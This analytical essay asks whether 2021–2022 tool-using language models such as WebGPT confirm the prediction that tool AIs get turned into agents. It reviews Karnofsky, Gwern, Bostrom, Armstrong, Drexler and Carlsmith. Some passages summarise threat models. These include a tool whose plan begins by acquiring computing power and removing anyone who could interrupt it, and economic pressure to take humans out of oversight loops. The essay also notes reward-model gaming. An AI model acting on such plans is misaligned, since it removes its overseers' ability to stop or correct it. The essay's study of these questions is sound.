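# Did the tool-using language models of 2021–2022 confirm that tool AIs get turned into agents?

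## What separates a tool from an agent, and where language models stood in 2020

In AI safety, a tool AI works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. An agent AI carries out the actions it selects, usually over several steps towards a goal. Some writers have hoped that tools alone could provide most of the benefits of very capable AI without the dangers of machines that act unsupervised. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that people would not keep to tools, because agents would be more useful to them. In 2021 and 2022, researchers gave language models (neural networks trained to predict text) a web browser, a robot and ordinary software to operate. Four systems from those years, WebGPT, SayCan, ReAct and ACT-1, seem at first to confirm the prediction, but they may also just reflect researchers' curiosity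 about what a new kind of model could do. Telling these explanations apart requires some care about what counts as an agent.

Route planning is the usual example. Google Maps compares routes and displays one, which the driver may follow or ignore. A self-driving car can run much the same calculation, but it then drives the route itself. If the calculation is wrong, the driver using Google Maps has a chance to notice before following the route.

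### Karnofsky's two steps

The example comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the essay explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with giving a superhuman AI safe goals. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. Gwern dates the essay to May 2013, but Karnofsky added an update to it in September 2012, and the *Holden Karnofsky* page on LessWrong, the forum where he posted it, gives May 2012.

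Karnofsky described the two kinds of system as short programs:

- Tool: (1) work out which action A would give the highest value of some quantity P, using a fixed body of data D; (2) report the result in a form that a person can use, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well.
- Agent: (1) make the same calculation; (2) do A.

His main claim was that software's calculations can be separated from the actions that follow them. Wherever programmers can isolate the calculation, they can make the software report the result instead of acting on it, and he thought this was possible for nearly all existing software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on air, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. He also suggested, without much confidence, that intelligence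 involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any of them. If so, even a very powerful AI could run as a tool. He argued that such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because its program contains no instruction to maximise P.

But if a tool and an agent differ only in the last line, anyone who has the tool can make the agent by changing that line. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted this part of the essay, pointed out that the technology for a very general tool would also be the technology for a very general agent, and that people already wanted agents.

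The fixed body of data causes a different difficulty. A system that answers questions well will often need to look something up, which is an action. Karnofsky would allow a tool a small, safe, predetermined set of actions for gathering data, such as Google queries, and its operators could gradually drop human review of further data collection once they had seen that it worked. This allowance is sensible but broad. A system that writes its own search queries, opens some of the results and stops when it has enough could be called a tool with a few permitted lookups or an agent that operates on web pages, and Karnofsky's definitions do not settle which.

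### A matter of degree

Cases like this are easier to handle if agency comes in degrees, which is how Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat it. They name four characteristics. The more of them a system has, especially in combination, the more agentic it is:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal that people give it without their spelling out how.
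- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as though someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

Karnofsky's distinction is almost entirely about directness of impact. Chan and colleagues think directness is not enough to make a system an agent, and they give the factory robot as a counterexample. It may run for weeks without an operator, so it is highly autonomous, but they would not call it an agent because it works only within the factory and affects only the product it makes.

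Their main example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks on the results, reads the papers, goes through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would look through the literature on the internet by itself, as they say WebGPT could do to some extent.

The browsing system differs most from the search engine in underspecification, since it needs an instruction only at the start rather than at every turn. The two also differ in planning, because the browsing system's fifth query can depend on what the first four found, while a search engine treats each query more or less afresh. The difference in goal-directedness is less clear, since engineers also tune search engines towards an objective, though that objective covers a page of results rather than a finished review. The difference in directness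 of impact is small. Nobody approves the browsing system's individual clicks, but its final output is still a document for someone to read.

A browsing system can be much more agentic than a search engine and still, like a tool, leave the final decision to a person. But as Chan and colleagues note, the user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant and loses the ability to do so.

The scheme gives the four characteristics no weights, so it cannot be used to rank a system that plans at length but only writes reports against one that acts directly on simple orders. It works better for comparing two ways of doing the same job. That is enough to assess whether systems are becoming more agentic, as Chan and colleagues expected for reasons ranging from profit to scientific prestige.

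### GPT-3 in 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, ranked low on most of these measures. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced it as a network with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages, books and Wikipedia. The model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, and training changes the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write something new, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and anything outside that window did not affect its output.

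OpenAI (2020) began offering access to GPT-3 that June through a "text in, text out" interface. A customer sent text and got back a continuation. GPT-3 could not open a web page or check a fact, and it kept no memory from one request to the next. It did score fairly well on underspecification, since a few examples were often enough to show it what task to perform.

GPT-3 was less transparent than the tool Karnofsky had in mind, and in that respect a worse tool. His would list its options with their scores, so that the user could see why it recommended what it did. GPT-3 only produced likely text, and Brown and colleagues admitted that its decisions were not easy to interpret.

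The customer also decided whether a person would see the text before software acted on it. OpenAI's interface returned the text to the customer's software, which could show it to someone or act on it, so the second step in Karnofsky's scheme, report or execute, was left to the application rather than the model. OpenAI did require a review of each application before it went live, and it listed keeping a human in the loop among the constraints that could make an application safer. But its concern at the time was mostly misuse, such as spam and harassment, rather than agents that slip out of control.

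In Annette Zimmermann's symposium *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent", because it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. But he thought it might serve as an engine "under the hood" of many agents, and if so, we should assess those larger systems for agency.

Brown and colleagues also suggested, in their section on limitations, that useful language systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. They expected pure prediction to run into limits for technical reasons, because it treats every token as equally important and because a model that has only read text lacks a lot of context about the physical world. Their proposed remedies included learning the objective from people and further training with rewards.

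### How to get a text predictor to do a job

The simplest method is prompting, which means steering a trained model through its input text, without changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which requires a model to supply the last word of a passage. With no examples, GPT-3 got 76% right. Part of the problem was that nothing in the passage shows that the answer should be exactly one word, so a text predictor also gives weight to longer continuations. When the researchers put several fill-in-the-blank examples before the question, accuracy rose to 86%.

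Fine-tuning does change the parameters, because it trains an already trained model further on data for a particular task. In Zimmermann's symposium, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, compared it to cramming for an exam, after which the student does better in that exam and possibly worse in others. She said prompting is more like walking into the exam and reading the instructions and some sample questions first.

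Operating software calls for something more. To a language model a command is one more piece of text, and it takes a surrounding program to read that text, carry out the command and put the result into the next prompt. The model has to write commands that the program will recognise. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, point out that a model trained only on ordinary text could not use their text-based browser, because it would not know the format of valid commands. They used four methods to get round this and to improve the answers:

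- Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy human demonstrators. People use the browser to answer questions, the researchers record each command, and they fine-tune the model to produce the same command in the same situation. A model trained this way is unlikely to become much better than the people it copies.
- A reward model is a second model that scores answers. People look at pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and the researchers train the reward model to predict these choices.
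- Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model attempts the task, the reward model scores the final answer, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.
- Rejection sampling, or best-of-n, involves no further training of the model that writes the answers. It produces n answers to the same question, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The price is more computation for every question.

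If the reward model gives answer A a score of r(A) and answer B a score of r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Because the scores only predict human approval, a model trained against them for long enough can learn to score well without giving better answers. To limit this, Nakano and colleagues added a penalty during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from the behaviour-cloned model.

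Rejection sampling makes the whole system more goal-directed, by Chan and colleagues' definition, without changing the model that writes the answers, so it matters which of the two one means. The model is no more directed at human approval than before, but the system now generates up to 64 answers and picks the one people would probably like best.

### Acting, pursuing a goal and having aims

People who ask whether something is an agent may be asking whether it acts, whether it pursues a goal over many steps, or whether it has aims of its own. The answers can differ for the same system. A script that checks a server and sends an email when the server goes down acts without anyone's approval, but it hardly pursues a goal over many steps. A chess program that only displays its recommendation can plan many moves ahead without acting. GPT-3, as OpenAI offered it in 2020, did not act, and although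 it could write out a plan, it could not find out whether any step had worked.

Much of the fear of agents depends on whether a system has aims of its own, which is harder to determine. A browsing system may go through twenty pages to answer a question, but a user asked the question and the people who trained the system set the standard for a good answer. Chan and colleagues deliberately define goal-directedness without requiring that a system have its own aims. It only has to behave as if it had an objective. They also set aside consciousness and moral agency.

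People disagreed about whether GPT-3 had goals. The forum post *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT* noted that a huge model for predicting text showed no sign of the goals and intentions that AI safety researchers discussed. A reply contrasted GPT-3 with a graphing calculator. Engineers know that a calculator has no goals because they wrote every step of its program, the reply argued, but people knew only how OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so goal-directed behaviour might already be there or might appear in a larger version. This is a fair reason to leave the question open, but a weak reason to think that GPT-3 had goals. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) later examined language models together with the extensions that make them agent-like, and concluded that a language model does not meet the necessary conditions for being an agent.

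Gwern's prediction could come true whether or not the systems have aims of their own. Someone who wants a flight booked needs a system that can act and complete all the steps, but doesn't particularly need it to have its own aims.

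## The prediction and its rivals, 2012 to 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in June 2012. According to LessWrong's page on *Tool AI*, he listed several ways in which a tool would be as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and noted that few leading thinkers on general AI were proposing tools at all. A later forum post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, adds his point that it is not obvious that people should, or will, build general AI as a tool. In the thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant argued that an advanced AI built on the wrong mathematics will fail in much the same way whatever its makers call it. That seems too strong for a tool whose user can spot bad advice, but bad advice gets harder to spot as the software becomes more capable than the user.

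The philosopher Nick Bostrom made two further points in *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that Gwern quotes at length. The first was that software able to learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage, because a modern economy has too many varied tasks for anyone to write special software for them all, and some would change before the software was ready. The second was that a very capable tool could be dangerous. It has to search through possible plans, and if its programmers specify only what counts as success, it may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom thought it might then be better to build an agent openly, because the programmers could see more easily which criteria decide its output. But his scenario requires the software to have some way of carrying out the plan, which Karnofsky wanted to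 withhold.

Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argued that the plans a tool suggests could turn it into an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the tool is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the cleverest. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might not say so explicitly. It could have this as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool so often that it was in effect making their decisions. One commenter objected that a person who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get the route to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would stop. Another replied that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan could still create an agent.

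Armstrong's argument depends on a planner that counts itself among its owner's resources, which neither a route planner nor GPT-3 did. Two shorter comments under the post are closer to what happened later. In one, the commenter described the move from answering questions to acting as a natural progression in automating any process. In the other, the commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

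### Why people would pay for agents

Gwern's 2016 essay is mostly about those small steps. The "want" in its title is a figure of speech, since people are the ones who turn tools into agents. He argues that people want to find a particular photo again, not to get a low error score on an image recognition test. Investors want money more than excellent advice about a stock that will be a bargain for a few microseconds. Google Maps users want to be at their destination, preferably without driving there.

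Gwern's argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. When the person takes half the time, a machine ten times faster makes the process 1.8 times faster, a machine a hundred times faster makes it 1.98 times faster, and no improvement to the machine can more than double the speed. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and such a limit would be crippling.

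The law also explains why the pressure to remove people grows as machines improve. If a job takes ten minutes of machine work and ten minutes of human checking, removing the person makes it twice as fast. Once the machine work takes only one minute, removing the person cuts the job from eleven minutes to one, making it eleven times as fast.

Trading is a favourable example for Gwern, however, because the speed of each trade matters so much. An insurer with a backlog of claims can hire more reviewers to work in parallel. Each claim takes just as long to review, but the insurer handles more of them, and the question becomes whether the reviewers are worth their wages.

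That depends on what errors cost. Imagine a company whose AI system approves refunds, with a person checking each one at a cost of $2. The checker catches three quarters of the system's errors. Dropping the check pays if $2 is more than the average loss that the check prevents:

| Errors by the AI system | Cost of one error | Average loss the check prevents, per refund | Effect of dropping the check, per refund |
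|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 | $0.60 | $1.40 gained |
| 2% | $1,000 | $15.00 | $13.00 lost |
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $1.50 | $0.50 gained |

If each error costs $1,000, the company should keep the checker while the system gets 2% of refunds wrong and drop the checker when that rate falls to 0.2%. At the lower rate, the check prevents 1.5 errors in every thousand refunds. A checker who also overturns two correct decisions in every thousand would do more harm than good, even if the checker worked for free.

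Gwern thinks this had already happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players, who were no longer always grandmasters, mostly picked among moves the program suggested. He writes that from around 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. He suggests something similar about airliners, where human error causes most accidents, and thinks it unclear whether pilots make flying safer on balance. But airlines still put pilots in the cockpit, so the example also counts against his predictions of what people will do.

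Rare, very large losses are the hardest case for the economic argument. If one refund in 100,000 costs the company $1 million, such losses add $10 to the average cost of a refund. Yet after 20,000 refunds, there is still about an 80% chance that the company has never had one, and judging by its records, the check would look like a waste of money. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, and argues that no firm in that business could keep many people in its loops and stay profitable. A company may also drop the check because somebody else will pay for the errors.

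Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disaster could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there". That claim is almost impossible to refute, because even if nobody adopted agents, the pressure could still exist and be outweighed by something stronger. His bolder claim, that people will systematically prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, can be tested, most fairly where errors do little harm and there is little regulation.

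### Why agents would reason and learn better

Gwern considers the performance argument more important. He argues that any system that learns or reasons has to choose what to look at, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. A system that learns to make these choices well should do better than one whose designers fixed them in advance. He applies this argument at several levels.

The lowest level is the computation of a single answer. Attention mechanisms let a neural network focus on the parts of its input that matter, and they greatly improved translation and image captioning. Other networks control how long they keep computing. Their designers penalize each extra step during training, because a network trained only to avoid errors would compute for as long as possible on every input. Some networks also learn when to write to and read from an external memory.

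Training offers more choices, such as which examples to study next and how much to adjust the network after each one. The gain is largest when the learner can ask for new examples, which researchers call active learning. Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is either "low" or "high", and the learner has to find the point where one becomes the other. Getting within ε of that point takes on the order of 1/ε randomly picked examples. A learner that can choose its examples asks about the midpoint, discards half of the range and repeats, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. For an accuracy of one thousandth, that is about ten questions instead of roughly a thousand. Gwern takes this result from a survey of active learning and acknowledges that it concerns a toy problem. Noisy answers would reduce the advantage.

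The design of the network is one level up. Researchers normally choose the number of layers and how they connect, but in 2016 several groups used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to design others. In *2016 News*, Gwern called their papers particularly surprising and noted that researchers were increasingly using reinforcement learning to control a network's memory or components.

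The highest level is the outside world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never occur in human games. A robot arm is a clearer example. A large collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that could only study the collection would have nothing to learn from, but a system that can move the arm can try its best guess, see how it fails and try a better one.

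Copying people has another weakness for any system that takes many steps. Good players avoid terrible positions, so records of their games contain little about how to get out of one. Gwern cites a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell on how such errors build up. Suppose a copying system has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and then keeps making mistakes because it is in situations its examples don't cover. It will make about half a mistake on average over ten steps and about two over twenty, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the mistakes. A system that practises gets into bad positions during training and can learn how to get out of them.

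This is good evidence that choosing helps, but much of it has little to do with Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. An attention mechanism does nothing outside the network. A program that has played millions of games against itself can still show its recommended move to a person and wait. Gwern offers YouTube as a case of a firm upgrading from a tool to an agent. Its engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, but even this system only recommended videos, and viewers still decided whether to watch them.

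Gwern would reply that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings. Millions of drivers follow Google Maps, which changes the traffic, and Google adjusts the product according to how people use it. He therefore suggests that Google Maps may already be a "secret agent". This is partly right, but it makes his prediction too easy to confirm, because if Karnofsky's main example of a tool was an agent all along, nobody needed to turn it into one.

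### The superset proof

Gwern also gives a proof, which he calls trivial, that agents can always match tools. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can choose only to report. The strategies open to a tool are therefore a subset of those open to an agent, so the agent's best strategy is at least as good as the tool's. The agent can do better where acting is useful.

This is true of the best possible agent and the best possible tool. The systems people build have to learn their strategies, and Gwern attaches conditions about learning to the proof.

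The agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help. Suppose it answers 60% of a certain kind of question correctly whether or not it searches the web first. After ten attempts with searching and ten without, searching has about a 41% chance of looking better by luck, and the agent may keep searching needlessly. With hundreds of possible actions, some useless ones will almost certainly look good for a while.

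It also needs a job that lasts long enough to repay the cost of exploring. For example, a tool might earn $10 a day, while an agent earns $5 a day for its first 30 days, as it experiments, and $12 a day after that. The agent is $150 behind when it stops experimenting and needs another 75 days to catch up, so the tool is the better choice for any project shorter than 105 days.

The conditions about data and horizon both assume that an agent can recover from the losses it incurs while exploring. That is reasonable in a board game, where losing does almost no harm. But a robot that drops a patient, or a trading program that bankrupts its owner, has no chance to apply what it has learned.

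The comparison also leaves out the person who carries out a tool's advice, who may know things the software does not. An agent that is free to ask the same person for a decision can match this arrangement, so the proof still holds. But then the best agent for some jobs might be one that always asks, which is effectively a tool. Gwern concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still think agents and tools equally intelligent. He also admits that the additional choices make a system harder to build and can make it much more expensive to train, though he expects it to perform better eventually. The proof rules out the best tools beating the best agents, but it is little help in predicting which would be ahead in any particular year.

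### What the essay contained before 2021

Gwern has revised the essay over the years, so its present text doesn't reliably show what he predicted in advance. His index of writing on AI safety, the *'AI safety' tag*, dates the essay to 2016, but the current version discusses GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). The talk that mentioned YouTube's improvement took place in May 2019.

Citations by other writers help date the economic argument. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of general AI, attributes to Bostrom and Gwern the worry that people will not be able to resist building agents, especially when several organisations are competing. A footnote in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is better evidence. It quotes the whole passage about what people and the free market want, including the examples of stocks and driving, and dates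 it to 2018. The quoted wording matches the current text.

There is also early evidence of the performance argument, though it is less exact. Carlsmith refers readers to the 2016 essay on the idea that a system can benefit from planning how to train and how to learn from experience. A LessWrong user's May 2019 link to the essay included the words "The Power of Agency" in its title.

The summary at the top of the current page lists, among the things an agent can learn to choose, how to make use of "external software or large databases or the Internet". If this line was written in 2016, it was a remarkable anticipation of language models with browsers, but by 2022 it would only have described existing ones. None of the early references covers the line, so its date remains uncertain.

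Related passages in the body of the essay cite work from 2016 to 2018 on systems that query databases and on one that learned to search YouTube for useful training videos. These passages suggest that Gwern had the general idea early on, but he could have written them any time after the cited work appeared. The YouTube system also searched for material to learn from, not for the answer to a user's question. It is therefore safer to credit him with the broad claim that choosing what to look at improves answers than with a forecast of web-browsing language models.

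### Narrow services and people with goals

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the most developed case against the prediction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each good at one kind of task. *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains the idea with an analogy. The human body can run, lift and fight because evolution had to put all these abilities into one animal. Engineers could separate them, and built the car, the crane and the gun, each far better at its job than any body. Evolution also put writing, inventing and planning into one mind, together with goals and drives, but engineers don't need to do the same. In 2019 Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate systems, and nobody seemed to gain from merging them.

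In Drexler's picture, a service only turns inputs into outputs within its own field. According to *Book Review*, services could help with many parts of AI research, but people would still apply the results and build the next system. Someone could in theory automate the whole process, but it would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. Drexler assumed that someone would eventually build an agent, and he hoped that services would help protect the world from it. Gwern responds to this only in one line of a list of links, where he notes Drexler's view that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

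Drexler's analogy is a good argument for specialisation but not for tools, because a specialised system can still be an agent. A self-driving car is an agent even though it does one narrow job, and GPT-3 could do many jobs without being one. A service that only books flights would fit into Drexler's economy, but if it makes the bookings itself, it also confirms part of Gwern's prediction. They disagree more clearly about long projects with many different parts, such as running a company or a research programme. Drexler expected people to go on connecting the parts, while Gwern expected people to become the bottleneck.

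GPT-3 fitted neither picture very well. One network translated, answered questions and wrote code, so a single general system could replace many narrow ones. But OpenAI had trained it to predict a fixed collection of text, and Gwern's essay describes a system that learns only from fixed data as unable to improve itself through its own efforts.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety, raised a different doubt in *Will Humans Build Goal-Directed Agents?* (2019). That people want AI to help them reach their goals shows only that the person and the AI together will pursue a goal, not that the AI will have goals of its own. The person might decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI might plan only for that day. Shah did not claim that this would be safe, and he accepted that once an AI is much more intelligent than its user, it probably makes sense to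 delegate most decisions to it. He also noted that a system can act without pursuing a goal of its own, as when it has simply learned to imitate someone who acts.

Shah's doubt does little to weaken Gwern's prediction, which does not require systems with aims of their own. Firms could let systems work for hours or days at a time and still pay more for ones that don't set their own long-term goals.

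### Carlsmith's three incentives

By April 2021, eight months before WebGPT, Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had examined these arguments more cautiously than Gwern. Carlsmith asks whether people will have strong incentives to build systems capable of "agentic planning", which he defines as using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. His definition differs from Karnofsky's. A system that can only answer questions may qualify if it plans how to find the answer, but writing a business plan on request is not enough to qualify.

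He finds three incentives. The main one is that planning is useful. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions for their likely results, often in new situations with little room for trial and error, and software that cannot do this will be of limited help. The second is that planners may be the easiest systems to build with the available methods, even for jobs that do not require planning. If the easiest way to automate many tasks is to train one system that learns new tasks quickly, and the easiest way to get such a system is to train a planner, developers will build planners even if they do not especially want them. Third, planning might appear as a by-product when developers train a system hard enough on something else, such as predicting text.

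Carlsmith takes the doubts seriously. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need agentic planning, and perhaps most valuable work will turn out to be similar. Specialised systems may need less planning, and the risks of systems that plan could push developers towards other designs. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting that an AI will need a certain ability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars in 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected good driving to require it. It was also unclear whether the systems that wrote code or played the video game *StarCraft* planned at all.

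He also considers whether several tools could together form an agent. One system could suggest plans for a company, another could predict the earnings from each plan, a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. None of them would be trying to run the company, but together they would run it. This is a problem for Drexler's view, because a world full of narrow services would already have most of the parts of an agent. People could do some of the steps, including the oversight, and Carlsmith thinks this might be a valuable check. But like Gwern, he expects the pressure for efficiency to work against that check as the other steps get faster.

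Carlsmith gave most weight to usefulness, and said he would be substantially comforted to learn that other systems could do the same work. He estimated an 80% chance of strong incentives to build highly capable planners that understand how power works in the real world, assuming it becomes feasible to build them. His forecast ran to 2070 and concerned systems far more capable than GPT-3, so the events of the following two years could be only weak evidence for or against it.

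### Four predictions to check

Gwern's essay is about AI in general and contains no forecast for particular years. It does imply four things that one can check against the language models of 2021 and 2022:

1. **Users will want the deed and not the advice.** When an acting system and an advising system do the same job about equally well, people should choose the acting one and pay for it. An impressive demonstration is weak evidence, because researchers may build one out of curiosity. Sales and continued use are better evidence, and so are investors' bets on future sales.
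2. **Acting will improve answers.** The same model should answer the same questions better when it can look things up, run calculations or try things out. If it does equally well without these actions, the performance argument fails for that task, however well the system sells.
3. **Reinforcement learning will be the route.** Systems that learn by trial and reward should beat systems that copy people or simply follow a prompt. This needs a strict reading. In a remark that he cannot have written before 2020, since it mentions GPT-3, Gwern counts imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning, and on that definition almost any training method would confirm the prediction.
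4. **Firms will take people out of the loop.** The share of actions that a person approves should fall as systems become more reliable, and it should fall soonest where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo. A laboratory that lets a robot move without asking permission, with a researcher standing beside the emergency stop, has not yet taken anyone out of the loop.

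## WebGPT, December 2021: a language model that browses to answer questions

OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021, eighteen months after it began offering access to GPT-3. GPT-3 wrote fluent answers to factual questions, but many were false, and readers could not see where its claims came from. WebGPT was GPT-3 with further training and a simple web browser. It searched the web, copied useful passages and wrote answers that cited them.

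### One question, up to a hundred actions

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the browser with a question about how to train neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. A program gives the model a written description of the browser's state. It starts with the question, the passages the model has quoted and the actions it has taken. It then gives the current page's title, part of the page's text with each link numbered, and the number of actions left. The last line is a prompt for the next action.

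In the example, the model has used four of its 100 actions. It searched for advice on training crows, opened a page on a site about birds, quoted a sentence about crows giving gifts to humans, and went back to the search results. It could now open another result, such as an article on making friends with crows, or try a different search.

The model has ten commands. It can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll down, scroll up, jump to the top or go back. The other two end the browsing, either to write an answer or to decline a question as nonsensical or controversial. If the model writes anything else, the program ignores it but still counts it as an action.

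After each command, the program writes a new description, which is the model's only memory of what it has done. If the model moves on from a useful paragraph without quoting it, it has to find the paragraph again to use it.

Browsing stops when the model ends it, runs out of actions or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. The model then writes an answer only if it has quoted something. In that case, the program gives it only the question and the numbered quotes to work from.

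WebGPT is close to what Gwern describes in the performance argument, because the model chooses what to look at, what to keep and when to stop.

### Five thousand hours of human work

The researchers hired 56 contractors and built them a graphical version of the same browser. The contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations at around 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,500 hours in total. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers at around 10 minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

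The contractors who compared answers judged whether a reliable quoted source supported each claim or whether it was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether the claim was true, which would have taken expertise they often lacked. They also rated the answers on several other scales, but Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equally good in training. In a 2022 interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, John Schulman, one of the project's leaders, said it was frustrating that the team had collected much more information about each answer but that using it hardly improved the results.

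When two contractors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. With judgments this noisy, even a clearly better answer will sometimes lose, which tends to pull the scores towards 50%.

### How good the answers were

The best system used the largest GPT-3 model and combined behaviour cloning with best-of-64. It started browsing from scratch for each of the 64 attempts, so one answer could take up to 6,400 browsing actions.

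Judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. The margin is small, but a model that only copies people seldom outperforms them, so the advantage probably came from using the reward model to select answers.

Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers seldom have any, and hired new judges, who received only brief instructions. The result is more impressive than the one against the demonstrators, but it is weaker evidence. Some questions on the forum attract only a few careless answers, and people go there for original explanations in simple words, which the researchers did not ask the judges to reward. Nakano and colleagues also consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful.

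The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people. The second measure is needed because "I have no comment" counts as true. With one of the two prompts they tried, GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions.

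WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. Its answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that you might cut yourself and people might be angry with you, while GPT-3's answer with the other prompt was seven years of bad luck. But another of WebGPT's answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and the researchers suspected this was because the ELI5 questions had not prepared it for questions designed to mislead.

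### What the browsing added

The second of the four predictions was that acting would improve answers. The TruthfulQA result is poor evidence for it, because WebGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than web access. It was also trained on human demonstrations, and it had a reward model built from human preferences and up to 64 attempts at each question.

A smaller experiment in an appendix separates some of these. The researchers gave short questions from trivia websites to the version of WebGPT that had only learned to copy demonstrators, with no reward model and one attempt per question. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 such questions to turn WebGPT's long answers into short ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 in the same way without WebGPT's answers. The table also includes a version of UnitedQA, an earlier system that answered from a fixed collection of documents. The right-hand column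 covers only questions where neither the question nor its answer appeared in the dataset's training questions.

| System | All questions | Questions with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 58.7% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3 with WebGPT's answers | 69.5% | 52.4% |
| UnitedQA-E | 68.9% | 44.3% |

Looking things up removed about a quarter of GPT-3's errors without any use of human preferences. Schulman recalled on TalkRL that the project started with trivia questions, and that web search raised the model's accuracy so easily that the team soon moved on to longer answers.

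However, UnitedQA did nearly as well overall without a browser, and a hybrid version of it scored slightly higher than WebGPT, at 70.5%. WebGPT had a clear lead on the questions with no overlap, but it used far more computation and the live web, while UnitedQA had trained on many more trivia questions. The experiment is good evidence that access to documents helps, but it doesn't show that a model does better by deciding for itself how to search them, which is what the performance argument requires.

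In July 2021, five months before WebGPT, Facebook's AI laboratory published *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), which described a chat system that connected a language model to a search engine. Nakano and colleagues do not cite it. Komeili and colleagues wanted to stop chatbots from making up facts and to let them use information newer than their training data. One network turned the conversation into a search query, and a second used the conversation and the search results to write a reply. The system could not follow a link or decide to search again after reading the results, so it was much less agentic than WebGPT.

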